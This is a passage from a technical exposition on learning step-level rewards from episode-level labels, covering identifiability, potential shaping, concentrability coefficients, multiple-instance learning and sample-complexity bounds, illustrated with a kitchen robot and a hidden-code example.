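$$\log \frac{P(\text{first preferred})}{P(\text{second preferred})} = \beta\,(G_1 - G_2),$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two returns and β measures how consistently people choose the better episode. If the learner knows β, the frequency of mistakes reveals how far apart the returns are. People who never made mistakes would reveal only the order.

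Knowing the order of episodes by return is not always enough to choose a policy. Suppose three episodes have returns of 4, 3 and 0. The middle episode is better than an even chance of the best or the worst, whose average return is 2. If the returns were 4, 1 and 0, the order would be the same but the gamble would be better. Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free comparisons are not enough to find the best policy when chance affects the outcome. The extra information in noisy comparisons depends on people making mistakes the way the formula describes, which is a strong assumption.

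Skalse and colleagues also found that, when rewards depend only on states and actions, comparing whole episodes leaves the same ambiguity as watching an agent that usually, but not always, picks the better action. Cao and colleagues had shown that, whatever value is assigned to each state, some set of rewards explains everything the agent does. Watching the agent therefore leaves one free number per state in the rewards.

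### When ambiguity changes the best policy

Potential shaping is harmless when the agent trains in the environment that the labels came from. It changes the value of every plan from a given state by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) studied finite episodes with an agent that favours better actions but also receives a bonus for varying them, so it tries each action some of the time. They proved that a change in rewards leaves this agent's behaviour the same exactly when the change is a potential shaping, ignoring steps that never occur.

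So exact labels for every possible episode determine everything about the rewards that would affect such an agent. They also determine the *advantage* of each step, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state. Shaping lowers both the action's value and the average by Φ(s), so the difference between them stays the same. The advantage therefore measures how good a decision was even when its reward cannot be identified.

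The kitchen robot went wrong because its labels did not cover every possible episode, and none of the first three episodes ended with a wet floor. If every episode had to end with a dry floor, no episode's label could separate the value of a spill from the value of a wipe, but the robot would not need to separate them to make any decision.

A change in the environment can make this harmless ambiguity harmful. Suppose the robot, which learned that a spill and a wipe are worth −1 each, moves to a kitchen where spills dry by themselves. Fetching an item carelessly now appears to be worth 2 − 1 = 1, though it is still really worth −1. The estimate is wrong because the robot no longer needs to wipe, and the wipe used to cancel the potential of the wet floor.

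Skalse and colleagues proved a more drastic result for learning rewards from behaviour, when rewards may depend on the next state. If an action's probabilities of leading to each state change in the new environment, the learned reward for that action can have any average value there. Episode labels are less vulnerable because each one belongs to an episode whose actual outcomes were recorded, but they contain no information about outcomes that were impossible in the old environment.

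Varying the environment can also help determine step rewards. Cao and colleagues showed that watching agents with the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments determines those rewards up to a constant. For episode labels, the count-vector condition explains why this variety helps. A single labelled episode with a spill in the self-drying kitchen provides the needed mixture of steps, which could not occur in the old kitchen.

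| Change in rewards that leaves the labels the same | Best policy stays the same if | Best policy may change if |
|---|---|---|
| Trading value between steps that always occur together | New policies also keep them together | A policy takes one without the other |
| Moving reward between time steps | Every episode runs to its full length | The agent can stop early |
| Potential shaping | The environment stays the same | Actions have new results but keep their old rewards |
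| Adding a constant to every step, with comparisons only | All episodes have equal length | The agent can shorten or prolong an episode |
| Changing the rewards of steps that never occurred | The agent still never takes them | The agent starts taking them |

The middle column assumes that training adds up the learned rewards. If training uses the minimum instead, as Cheng and colleagues recommend, shaping matters even in the same environment, because it can change which step scores lowest.

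Learned rewards can also be wrong in other ways without spoiling the policy. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) give the general condition that, at every point, any action that maximises the total of the step rewards must also maximise the final outcome. Rewards that overestimate a fetch at 3 instead of 2 could easily meet this condition. But finding the step that ruined an episode requires the correct rewards, or at least the correct advantages.

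### Clearing and blaming steps

Under the weakest-link rule, a single harmful step makes an episode bad. Whether episode labels determine the reward of each step then depends on which types of step occur together in good and bad episodes, not on how many steps of each type there are.

Every step in a good episode is harmless. If a harmless step never occurs in a good episode, we can't infer from the labels that it is harmless. Every episode that contains it is already bad, so calling it harmful as well would not contradict any label.

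To prove that a step is harmful, the learner needs a bad episode that contains no other suspect, meaning that good episodes have cleared all its other steps. Without such an episode, the other suspects could explain every failure. All step types are therefore identifiable exactly when

- every harmless type occurs in at least one good episode, and
- every harmful type occurs in at least one bad episode that contains no other harmful type.

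Suppose the kitchen robot's labeller now follows this rule and regards only spills as harmful. Episodes 1 and 2 are labelled good, so fetching and idling are harmless. Episode 3 is labelled bad, so spilling, wiping or both must be harmful. Episode 4 is also labelled bad, and spilling is the only step in it that could be harmful, so spilling must be harmful. The labels still don't determine whether wiping is harmful, whereas when the label was the sum of the step rewards, episode 4 settled the value of both steps.

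If the robot wipes only after it has spilled something, wiping never occurs in a good episode, and we cannot learn from any number of such episodes that wiping is harmless. Somebody would have to wet the floor before the episode starts, so that the robot could wipe without having spilled anything.

This does no harm in the original kitchen, because once the robot has spilled, the episode is bad whatever the robot does next. But a robot that learned to treat wiping as harmful would be useless for cleaning up other people's spills.

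This problem also arises in reasoning. A sentence such as "the sign above was wrong, so I will correct it" normally appears only after a mistake. If the labeller fails every solution that contains a mistake, even a corrected one, the sentence never appears in a passing solution. A learner could then infer that the sentence is a bad step and discourage the model from correcting itself. If the label depends only on the final answer, corrected solutions pass, and the learner can infer that the sentence is acceptable, but it will also infer that the mistake is.

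### Measuring how close rewards are to unidentifiable

So far, step rewards have been either identifiable or not. With noisy labels, a learner can also struggle when two sets of rewards predict labels that are different but almost the same. Ren and Xie measure this with the *reward process coefficient*:

$$\kappa_\mu(\sigma) = \sup_{r \neq r'} \frac{\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r_h - r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(R(\tau; r) - R(\tau; r'))^2\big]}.$$

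Here μ is the policy that collected the episodes, σ is the aggregation rule, and r and r′ are any two candidate sets of step rewards. The numerator measures how much the candidates differ step by step, and the denominator measures how much their predicted labels differ. The coefficient is the largest such ratio over all pairs of candidates. A large value means that two candidates can differ greatly in their step rewards and still predict nearly the same labels.

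If they disagree about the steps but predict identical labels, the denominator is zero and the coefficient is infinite. If they disagree only about steps that never occur in the data, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and Ren and Xie treat the ratio as zero. The coefficient therefore does not measure coverage, which is whether the steps appear in the data.

When an episode's label is the sum of its rewards at two steps, and rewards can depend on time, r′ can be higher than r by c at the first step and lower by c at the second without changing any label. The numerator is then 2c² and the denominator is 0, so the coefficient is infinite whatever episodes the learner has.

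This is consistent with Ren and Xie's remark that, for the sum, their bound on policy learning can be as good as if the coefficient were 1. That bound, like the one by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, concerns the values of policies, and the shift does not change which policy is better.

The coefficient becomes finite if something rules out the shift. Suppose the learner knows that idling is worth 0 at both steps, and the robot acts half of the time at each. Let p be the proportion of episodes in which it acts at exactly one of the two steps. The worst pair of candidates differ by δ about the first action and by −δ about the second. The numerator is then ½δ² + ½δ² = δ². The errors cancel whenever the robot acts twice, so the denominator is pδ², and

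$$\kappa = \frac{1}{p}.$$

If the robot decides independently at each step, p is ½ and the coefficient is 2. If it acts at just one of the steps in 1% of episodes, the coefficient is 100. The count-vector condition holds in both cases and fails only when p is 0. Ren and Xie show that the number of noisy labels needed to recover the rewards grows in proportion to the coefficient.

The aggregation rule can matter far more than the mixture of steps. Suppose the robot picks at random between two actions at each of H steps, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The learner must find out which action is right at each step. When the aggregation rule is the sum, the coefficient is 1.

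When an episode's label is the product of its step rewards, two candidates that disagree about every step predict different labels for only two of the $2^H$ possible episodes. These are the episodes in which one of the candidates gives every step full reward. Ren and Xie calculate a coefficient of at least $H \cdot 2^{H-1}$, which is 5,120 for ten steps.

When an episode's label is the maximum of its step rewards, even an unlimited number of labels may not determine the reward of each step. In one example, the last step of every episode has the highest possible reward, so every episode gets the same label whatever happened earlier. If the highest reward means "contains an error", every episode is labelled as containing an error, and the labels can never show that an earlier step was error-free.

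## How many labels are needed when step rewards add up?

Even when unlimited labels would determine everything that matters, a learner needs enough of them to average out the noise. When step rewards add up, researchers have worked out how the number of labels needed grows with the horizon, the required accuracy, and the mismatch between the labelled episodes and the policy being evaluated. Most of these results concern the value of a whole policy, which is much easier to learn than the reward of each step.

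### Coverage

Suppose an old policy produced the labelled episodes, and we want to predict the return of a new one. If the new policy often takes a step that the old one rarely took, few labels contain information about that step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie measure this mismatch with the *state-action concentrability coefficient*:

$$C_{sa}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}}) = \max_{h} \sup_{s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s,a)},$$

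where $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the policy that collected the data. If the coefficient is 10, every step that the new policy takes was at least a tenth as common in the data. If the new policy takes a step that never occurred there, the coefficient is infinite.

The *trajectory concentrability coefficient* is the largest ratio between two policies' probabilities of producing the same whole episode. Using it might seem necessary because each label belongs to a whole episode, but it can be exponentially larger than the state-action coefficient. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions at each of $H$ steps, and its choices don't affect which state comes next. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first action. The new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take that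 action at each step, so the state-action coefficient is 2 for any horizon. But the old policy took the first action at every step with probability only $2^{-H}$, so the trajectory coefficient is $2^H$, or about a million for 20 steps.

The difference disappears when the state contains the full history. In written reasoning, the state is all the text so far, so the last state and action make up the complete episode and the two coefficients are equal. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this for language models that choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their work was motivated by reasoning in language models, but it mainly benefits agents with more compact states, such as robots.

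### From episode labels to step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie turn data with episode labels into data with step rewards:

1. Split the labelled episodes into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a reward function $\hat r$ by least squares, so that its sums match the labels.
3. On the second half, replace each episode's label with the fitted reward of every step.
4. Run any learning algorithm that expects step rewards on this second half.

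Their Theorem 1 bounds the error that the fitted rewards introduce. Suppose the true reward function is one of $|\mathcal{R}|$ candidates and returns lie between 0 and 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where N is the number of labelled episodes and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. To get the error below ε, the learner needs about $H^3 C_{sa} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ of them. The bound grows polynomially with the horizon and doesn't involve the trajectory coefficient at all.

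Step 4 does require broad coverage. The algorithm fits one reward function before searching for a policy, so the search may find a policy that benefits from errors in that function. The guarantee for the final policy therefore uses the largest coefficient of any policy under consideration. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also describe a *pessimistic* version, which fits a separate reward function for each policy and evaluates the policy cautiously. This version needs good coverage only of the best policy.

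### Why the errors still cancel

For each episode τ, let f(τ) be the sum of the errors in its fitted step rewards. Least squares makes f(τ) small on episodes like those in the data, but errors that cancel there might not cancel in a new policy's episodes.

The *Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma* limits this danger. Up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \lesssim H^3\, C_{sa}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{off}}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

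The proof compares episodes that pass through the same state. Suppose two beginnings lead to one state, and their errors add up to +3 and −3. What happens after that state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so the same endings follow both beginnings. An ending with an error of −3 cancels the first beginning's error but brings the total after the second to −6, and no ending can cancel both. So if the total errors in the data are small, all common beginnings that lead to a state must have nearly the same error, and all common endings from it must have nearly the opposite error. This shared error depends only on the state, like the potentials in the previous section.

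States that break this pattern must be rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most $C_{sa}$ times as often, so most of its episodes pass only through states where the pattern holds. Even if such an episode joins the beginning of one old episode to the end of another, the errors nearly cancel. The proof avoids exponential growth by applying the coverage ratio to each step separately instead of multiplying the ratios of successive steps.

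Ren and Xie use a sharper inequality, which they credit to *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025):

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(\tau)]\big)^2 \le H\, C_{sa}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{off}}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

This bound has H in place of H³, but it limits only the average error, in which overestimates on some episodes can offset underestimates on others. Limiting the average error is enough to bound the error in a policy's value.

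We can see why a single factor of H is enough by treating the errors as rewards and computing each step's advantage under the old policy. The average of f under the new policy differs from its average under the old one by the average sum of these advantages over the new policy's episodes. In the old policy's episodes, the advantages of different steps are uncorrelated, so their average squares add up to no more than the variance of f. This means the advantages must be small when f varies little. Switching to the new policy raises each average square by at most a factor of $C_{sa}$, and adding up H steps contributes the factor H.

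An error that moves reward from one time step to another doesn't change any policy's value, so none of these bounds limits the error in a single step's reward. The labels are totals, and predicting a value only requires using totals from one policy to predict totals under another. The reward process coefficient measures how hard it is to recover the individual step rewards from those totals.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that if outcome supervision does worse than process supervision in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the labels. Their theorem supports this conclusion for training a policy when coverage is good, but not for finding the step that ruined an episode.

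### Advantages as step rewards

Some methods estimate how good a step is by letting the agent continue from it several times, in what are called *rollouts*, and looking at the outcomes. If a policy μ chooses every action after action a in state s, the average return from that step onwards is the *Q-value* $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$. Subtracting $V^{\mu}(s)$, the average return when μ also chooses the action in s, gives the *advantage* $A^{\mu}(s,a)$.

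Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that the advantages of any policy μ can serve as step rewards. The proof uses a standard identity:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)\Big].$$

Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest return, even if μ is a poor policy. When the learner only has estimates of the advantages, the possible loss grows with the estimation error, the horizon and the mismatch in coverage.

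Q-values don't have this property, because adding them up counts late rewards more than once. Suppose a robot can finish a job at the first step for a reward of 1 and earn nothing at the second, or wait and earn 0.6 at the second step. The Q-values are 1 and 0 for finishing at once, which add up to 1, and 0.6 and 0.6 for waiting, which add up to 1.2. A robot trained on Q-values would therefore wait and earn 0.4 less. If μ picks between the two options at random, its average return is 0.8, so finishing at once has an advantage of 0.2 and waiting has an advantage of −0.2. The second step's advantage is 0 in both cases, so a robot trained on advantages would correctly finish at once.

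Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the loss from using Q-values can be at least a third of the full range of returns, and they point out that the practice is common in training language models. Using Q-values to choose among actions in the same state does no harm, because there they differ from advantages only by a constant. The problem arises when training adds them up along an episode.

Advantages differ from the original step rewards. In a deterministic environment, $A^{\mu}(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^{\mu}(s') - V^{\mu}(s)$, which is the true reward after potential shaping and depends on μ. For example, a spill has only a slightly negative advantage if μ usually wipes it up and loses little by doing so, but a very negative one if μ walks away and the wet floor later causes an accident.

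### The price of having one label per episode

The bounds so far give numbers of labels that are sufficient. Ren and Xie also asked how many are necessary. Their algorithm, OPAC, fits step rewards and a value function together. Among the candidates that agree with the data, it favours those that make the current policy look worst, and then it improves the policy against them. If the collected data cover the best policy π* with coefficient $C_{sa}(\pi^*)$, the final policy's return is within ε of the best after about

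$$n = \frac{H^4\, C_{sa}(\pi^*)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labelled episodes, ignoring logarithms.

On the same scale, this bound is better than the older H³ bound of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie by a factor of H, despite its higher power of H. Ren and Xie let each step reward range from 0 to 1, so returns can reach H, while Jia, Rakhlin and Xie scale the whole return to lie between 0 and 1. An error of ε on the first scale is an error of ε/H on the second, so the older bound becomes H⁵/ε² on Ren and Xie's scale.

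Ren and Xie proved that no algorithm can do better than H⁴/ε² labels in general, even when $C_{sa}$ is only 2. Their example is a chain with one state at each step and two actions. One action has a reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, and the learner doesn't know which is which at any step. The data come from a policy that picks actions at random. Each label is H with probability R/H and 0 otherwise, where R is the episode's true return. The label equals R on average, even though it only takes the highest and lowest possible scores.

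To find the better action at one step, the learner can compare the average labels of the episodes that contain each action. The two averages differ by Δ. A single label is typically off by H/2, so after n episodes the noise in the difference is about H/√n, and the learner needs about H²/Δ² episodes. A wrong action lowers the reward by Δ, so guessing at every step loses about HΔ/2 per episode. The hardest case is when Δ is about ε/H, just large enough for this loss to be comparable to ε, and the learner then needs about H⁴/ε² episodes.

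For comparison, Ren and Xie cite *Policy Finetuning* (2021), which proved that learners with a label on every step can need H³/ε² episodes. They attribute the additional factor of H entirely to compressing H rewards into one label. However, the H³ bound comes from a different family of environments, where the learner faces a separate choice problem in each of many states, and it also grows with the number of states. The same rough calculation as above gives a direct comparison on the two-action chain:

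| Labels | Typical noise per label | Episodes needed, up to constants | With H = 20 and ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 0 or 1 for each step | 1/2 | H²/ε² | 400 |
| The total of those step labels | √H/2 | H³/ε² | 8,000 |
| A random 0 or H for the episode | H/2 | H⁴/ε² | 160,000 |

Adding up the step labels multiplies the number of labels needed by H, and making the episode label all-or-nothing multiplies it by H again. An episode label of 0 or H is the noisiest that the assumptions allow, so the lower bound describes a worst case. If the labels were exact totals, about H varied episodes would be enough to determine the reward at every step.

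Taken at face value, the published bounds imply that the robot would have to run 20 times as many 20-step episodes if people labelled whole episodes instead of steps. The number of judgements would be the same, since 160,000 episodes with one label each and 8,000 episodes with 20 step labels each both need 160,000. Episode labels would therefore save people's time only if judging an episode took less time than judging a single step.

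These figures describe how the number of labels grows and don't predict the actual number needed. The constant in the proof of the lower bound is about one in a million, so for H = 20 and ε = 1 the bound rules out almost nothing. The formula for the upper bound also leaves out the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. On the two-action chain there are $2^H$ candidates, so this logarithm is proportional to H, and the two bounds match less closely than their formulas suggest.

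The same method works when people only compare episodes. Ren and Xie replace the squared error with a loss suited to preferences and obtain the same dependence on H and coverage, multiplied by constants from the preference model. But those constants can be large. In the preference formula from the previous section, with β = 1 and returns between 0 and 20, people would choose the worst possible episode over a perfect one about twice in a billion comparisons. Such one-sided choices reveal almost nothing about the size of the difference in returns. In the corresponding bound by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, the error grows exponentially with the range of returns, and they regard this growth as inherent in this model of preferences.

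All these bounds depend on the label being a sum. Ren and Xie show that if the label instead records whether every step succeeded, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with H.

### Learning while acting

An agent that receives labels as it learns can choose which episodes to produce, so it can try steps that earlier episodes lacked. But it also performs badly while it experiments. *Regret* measures this cost as the total shortfall from the best policy over K episodes:

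$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k)\big).$$

If regret grows in proportion to √K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

Efroni and colleagues analysed summed labels in an environment with S states and A actions. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so choosing a policy is a *linear bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks a vector and sees a noisy weighted sum of its entries. If the agent already knows how the environment responds to its actions, it can choose the policy with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty. Its regret is then at most about SAH√K, but finding that policy is computationally intractable in general.

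Their practical alternative adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where the estimates are less certain, and then plans as if the noisy rewards were the true ones. Its regret is at most about $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt{K}$. If the agent must also learn how the environment behaves, the bound becomes about $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$, provided H is no larger than SA.

With step labels, the best achievable regret is about $H\sqrt{SAK}$. The bound for the intractable method is larger by a factor of √(SA), which is 10 for an environment with 25 states and 4 actions, so reaching the same average shortfall would take 100 times as many episodes. This extra factor can be avoided with episode labels. For a known environment, *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) reduces the regret to about $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$,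 even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. It also proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in that setting. Its bound equals the best known one for the same type of algorithm with step labels.

An agent could also skip estimating step rewards and make the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. Efroni and colleagues warn that the number of episodes this takes can grow exponentially with H when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

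In the pass-or-fail model of Chatterji and colleagues, an episode succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \phi(\tau)}},$$

where φ(τ) is a known list of the episode's features and w is an unknown list of weights. Their algorithm's regret also grows as √K, but it includes a factor that can be exponential in the size of the weights. When success is almost certain or almost impossible, a large change in the weighted sum barely changes the frequency of passes, so each label reveals little.

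Pass-or-fail labels also change the best policy, even if w · φ(τ) is a sum over steps. The best action can depend on what happened earlier in the episode as well as on the current state, because an agent that has started badly may do best to take risks, while one that is ahead should avoid them.

Those results apply to small environments or known features. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, allow large state spaces and general reward models. Their bound depends on *coverability*, the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data set could achieve for all policies at once, rather than on the coverage of a fixed data set. For models with d parameters and returns between 0 and 1, about $C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, which is within a factor of roughly H of a comparable result for step labels.

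Their algorithm has to fit the rewards and the value function together. Fitting the rewards first and then exploring with them can fail, because wrong rewards can lead the agent to a region where its episodes can't correct them, and it may then never find a good policy. The two-stage procedure of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie avoids this problem because its data are fixed in advance and already cover the relevant steps.

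Chen and colleagues also prove that learning from episode labels can take exponentially more episodes than learning from step labels, even when each episode has only two steps. In their example, the reward of each step comes from a simple model with d parameters, and the agent already knows how the environment behaves. An agent with step labels needs about d²/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best return, while one that sees only the sum needs a number exponential in d to get within 0.1. Labeling only the sum turns the task into a known hard search problem, where the reward is flat except near one unknown direction in d dimensions. This is consistent with their positive result, because coverability must be very poor when there are so many directions to try.

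### What human labels change

Most of these guarantees assume that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the data (or the environment) offer good coverage, and that the labels are unbiased, meaning that an episode's average label equals its return.

Coverage depends mainly on the agent that produced the episodes. If the robot was skilled, some mistakes may never appear in them, and careful labelling cannot make up for that. The first assumption is less likely to hold when people respond to something the recorded state leaves out, such as how often the robot has already dropped the same shirt.

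But people are more likely to violate the assumption of unbiased labels than any other, for instance by following the peak-end rule. More labels average out random errors but not systematic ones, so the learner becomes increasingly certain of the wrong rewards.

Suppose the labels are systematically off by typically $b$ points, and the learner has unlimited data and fits a table with one reward for each type of step. By the sharper inequality above, its estimate of a new policy's value can be wrong by up to roughly $b\sqrt{H\,C_{sa}}$. With $H = 20$ steps, a coefficient $C_{sa} = 2$ and a bias of one point on a 20-point scale, the error could reach about six points.

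## How many labels are needed when one bad step spoils the episode?

The polynomial bounds in the previous section hold when the label is a sum of step rewards. Under the weakest-link rule, a failing label shows only that at least one step was bad. The number of labels a learner needs depends mostly on its goal. Predicting which new episodes will fail takes few labels, even when episodes are long, but finding the bad steps, or a policy that avoids them, can take a number that grows exponentially with the horizon.

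### Bags of independent instances

Early work on the theory of multiple-instance learning studied how to predict the labels of bags. It used *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"), in which the learner must, with high probability, find a rule whose error rate is below some chosen ε. The rules were boxes, like those Dietterich and colleagues used for musk. An instance is positive if each of its d measurements lies within a certain range. Under the weakest-link rule, a "positive" step is an error, such as the robot moving too fast while its grip is too loose.

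Long and Tan (1998), in *PAC Learning Axis-Aligned Rectangles with Respect to Product Distributions from Multiple-Instance Examples*, found an algorithm that learns boxes from bags in polynomial time. They assumed that all instances in all bags are drawn independently from a single distribution, and that the d measurements are independent of one another. Their guarantee covers predicting whether a new bag contains a point inside the box, but not which point it is. The bound on running time grows with the twelfth power of the bag size, so doubling the bag size multiplies the bound by 4,096.

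Auer recounts that in 1997 he and his colleagues dropped the assumption about the measurements and improved the bounds considerably, but still needed independent instances. Blum and Kalai's *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* then reduced the number of bags needed to about $d^2 r/\varepsilon^2$, where r is the number of instances per bag, saving roughly another factor of r.

Blum and Kalai's result applies to far more than boxes. They showed that learning from bags reduces to the familiar problem of learning from single instances when some of the labels are wrong.

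### Giving each step its episode's label

The reduction picks one step at random from each episode and gives it the episode's label. A bad step always gets the right label, because its presence makes the episode bad. A good step gets the wrong label whenever at least one of the other H − 1 steps is bad. If each step is bad independently with probability p, this happens with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{H-1}.$$

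All the errors are good steps labeled bad, so theorists call this *one-sided random classification noise*. When 10% of steps are bad, a good step gets the wrong label 34% of the time in 5-step episodes and 99.4% of the time in 50-step episodes.

| Steps per episode | Good steps marked bad, if 10% of steps are bad | Occurrences until a good step gets the right label, on average | Good steps marked bad, if 1% of steps are bad |
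|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 1.5 | 4% |
| 20 | 86% | 7 | 17% |
| 50 | 99.4% | 175 | 39% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 34,000 | 63% |

Blum and Kalai proved that any class of rules learnable with one-sided noise is also learnable from bags of independent instances. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) point out that this result covers every problem researchers know how to learn efficiently from correctly labelled instances, because they also know how to learn each of these efficiently with one-sided noise. Nobody has proved that efficient learning from correct labels always implies efficient learning with one-sided noise.

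A polynomial guarantee can hold even when the noise is 99.997%, because it bounds the error on whole episodes (bags). If fewer than a fraction ε of the episodes are good, the learner can call every episode bad and be wrong less than ε of the time. Otherwise, a good step gets the right label with probability at least ε, so the noise cannot exceed 1 − ε.

Episode labels are useless for recovering step rewards when almost every episode is bad. If 10% of steps are bad and episodes have 50 steps, only 0.5% of episodes are good. A learner that calls every step bad is then right about 99.5% of episodes, even though it is wrong about 90% of steps.

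A learner can be sure that a type of step is harmless only if it occurs in a good episode, but can conclude that a type is probably harmful if it never occurs in a good episode. To keep the risk of judging a harmless type harmful below 5%, the learner needs to see the type in three bad episodes and no good ones when episodes have 5 steps, or in about 520 bad episodes and no good ones when they have 50.

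### When steps depend on one another

Each real step depends on the state that the previous step produced, so the steps in an episode are not independent draws. According to Zhou and colleagues, Auer and colleagues showed that learning boxes from bags is NP-hard if the instances in a bag may depend on one another. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time.

However, this is a limit on computing time, and a counting argument shows that the number of labels can stay small. Suppose the learner has M candidate rules for which steps are bad. Each of them determines which episodes are bad. A rule that mislabels more than a fraction ε of episodes agrees with n random labels with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such rule will therefore have failed after

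$$n = \frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

labels, and any rule that still fits predicts new episodes well. The argument makes no assumption about how the steps within an episode are related, and the horizon does not appear in the formula except through M. For boxes and other rules with continuous parameters, the number of rules that n episodes can tell apart grows polynomially with the total number of steps nH. The number of labels then grows only with the logarithm of H.

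Dependence matters more for the labels of individual steps, and it can make them harder or easier to recover. The kitchen robot wipes only after a spill, so the noise for wiping is 100%.

On the other hand, errors that cluster leave more episodes clean. Suppose 10% of steps are bad in 50-step episodes, as in the table, but the errors all fall in one fifth of the episodes, where half of the steps are bad. Only about 11% of good steps then occur in a bad episode, compared with 99.4% when errors are independent. Errors could easily cluster if, for instance, a robot's camera slips out of place and ruins many steps of the same run.

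### A hidden code

Ren and Xie proved that finding a good policy can require exponentially many labels when an episode succeeds only if every step does. Their example is the two-action chain from the previous section, except that one action at each step is now right and the other wrong. The right actions form a hidden code of H binary digits. The labelled episodes come from a policy that picks actions at random, so an episode matches the whole code and succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$.

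The label of a failed episode rules out only one of the $2^H$ possible codes, even though the data have excellent coverage as measured by the state-action coefficient, which is again only 2.

The proof compares two possible codes:

1. The data look exactly the same under both codes unless some episode matches one of them. Each episode does so with probability $2 \cdot 2^{-H}$, so the chance of a match among n episodes is at most $n \cdot 2^{1-H}$.
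2. Without a match, the learner cannot tell which code is the true one. For at least one of the two, it will be wrong half of the time or more.
3. If the learner is wrong about the code, there is a step at which its policy takes the right action with probability at most ½. The policy then fails at least half of its episodes, while the best policy always succeeds.

Together, these steps show that for some code the policy's success rate falls short of the best by an expected

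$$\frac{1}{4}\big(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H}\big)$$

or more. This is at least 1/8 as long as $n \cdot 2^{1-H} \le \frac{1}{2}$, which means $n \le 2^{H-2}$. With 20 steps, a learner therefore needs more than 262,144 episodes to get its expected shortfall below 1/8.

The number of episodes needed is even higher, because there are about a million possible codes instead of two. After 262,144 random episodes, the chance that at least one has matched the code is 22%. A learner that has seen no match can do little better than guess one of the remaining codes. Reducing the expected shortfall to 1/8 takes about 2.2 million episodes.

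Letting the agent choose its own episodes hardly helps. Even if it tried a different code each time, it would need about 524,000 attempts on average before the first success.

With a label on every step, one episode would reveal the whole code, since a wrong action shows that the other one was right. If each episode were labeled with its number of right actions, about 20 varied episodes would be enough. The actual label gives less information only because it is the product of the step labels, so a single wrong action makes it zero.

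Predicting the labels of new random episodes is easy even here. By the counting argument, fewer than 1,700 labels are enough for 99% accuracy with 95% confidence. In fact, the learner needs no labels, because predicting that every episode fails is wrong for about one episode in a million. But this prediction doesn't show which actions are right.

### Signals that fade with distance

The hidden code is an artificial worst case. Emadi gives a more general reason why outcomes may carry little information about individual steps, and it applies to factories as well as to reasoning. Whether a step goes well or badly changes the probabilities of the states that follow, such as being "on track" or "off track". Later steps add their own variation, which makes it harder to tell how the earlier step went.

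Emadi measures how different two distributions P and Q are by their *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_z \frac{(P(z)-Q(z))^2}{Q(z)}.$$

The *signal strength* Δ² is this divergence immediately after step t, between the case where the step went well and the case where it went wrong. The *contraction rate* η is the largest fraction of the divergence that can survive one further step. A rate of 1 means that nothing need be lost, and a rate of 0 means that a single step erases everything. With H − t steps still to go, at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ remains in the outcome. To tell the two cases apart with a total error of at most ε (the sum of the two error probabilities), a learner therefore needs at least

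$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes. Turning this around gives the *critical horizon*, the greatest distance from the end at which n outcomes could still reveal whether a step was good:

$$H_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\ln\!\big(n\Delta^2/(1-\varepsilon)^2\big)}{\ln(1/\eta)} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

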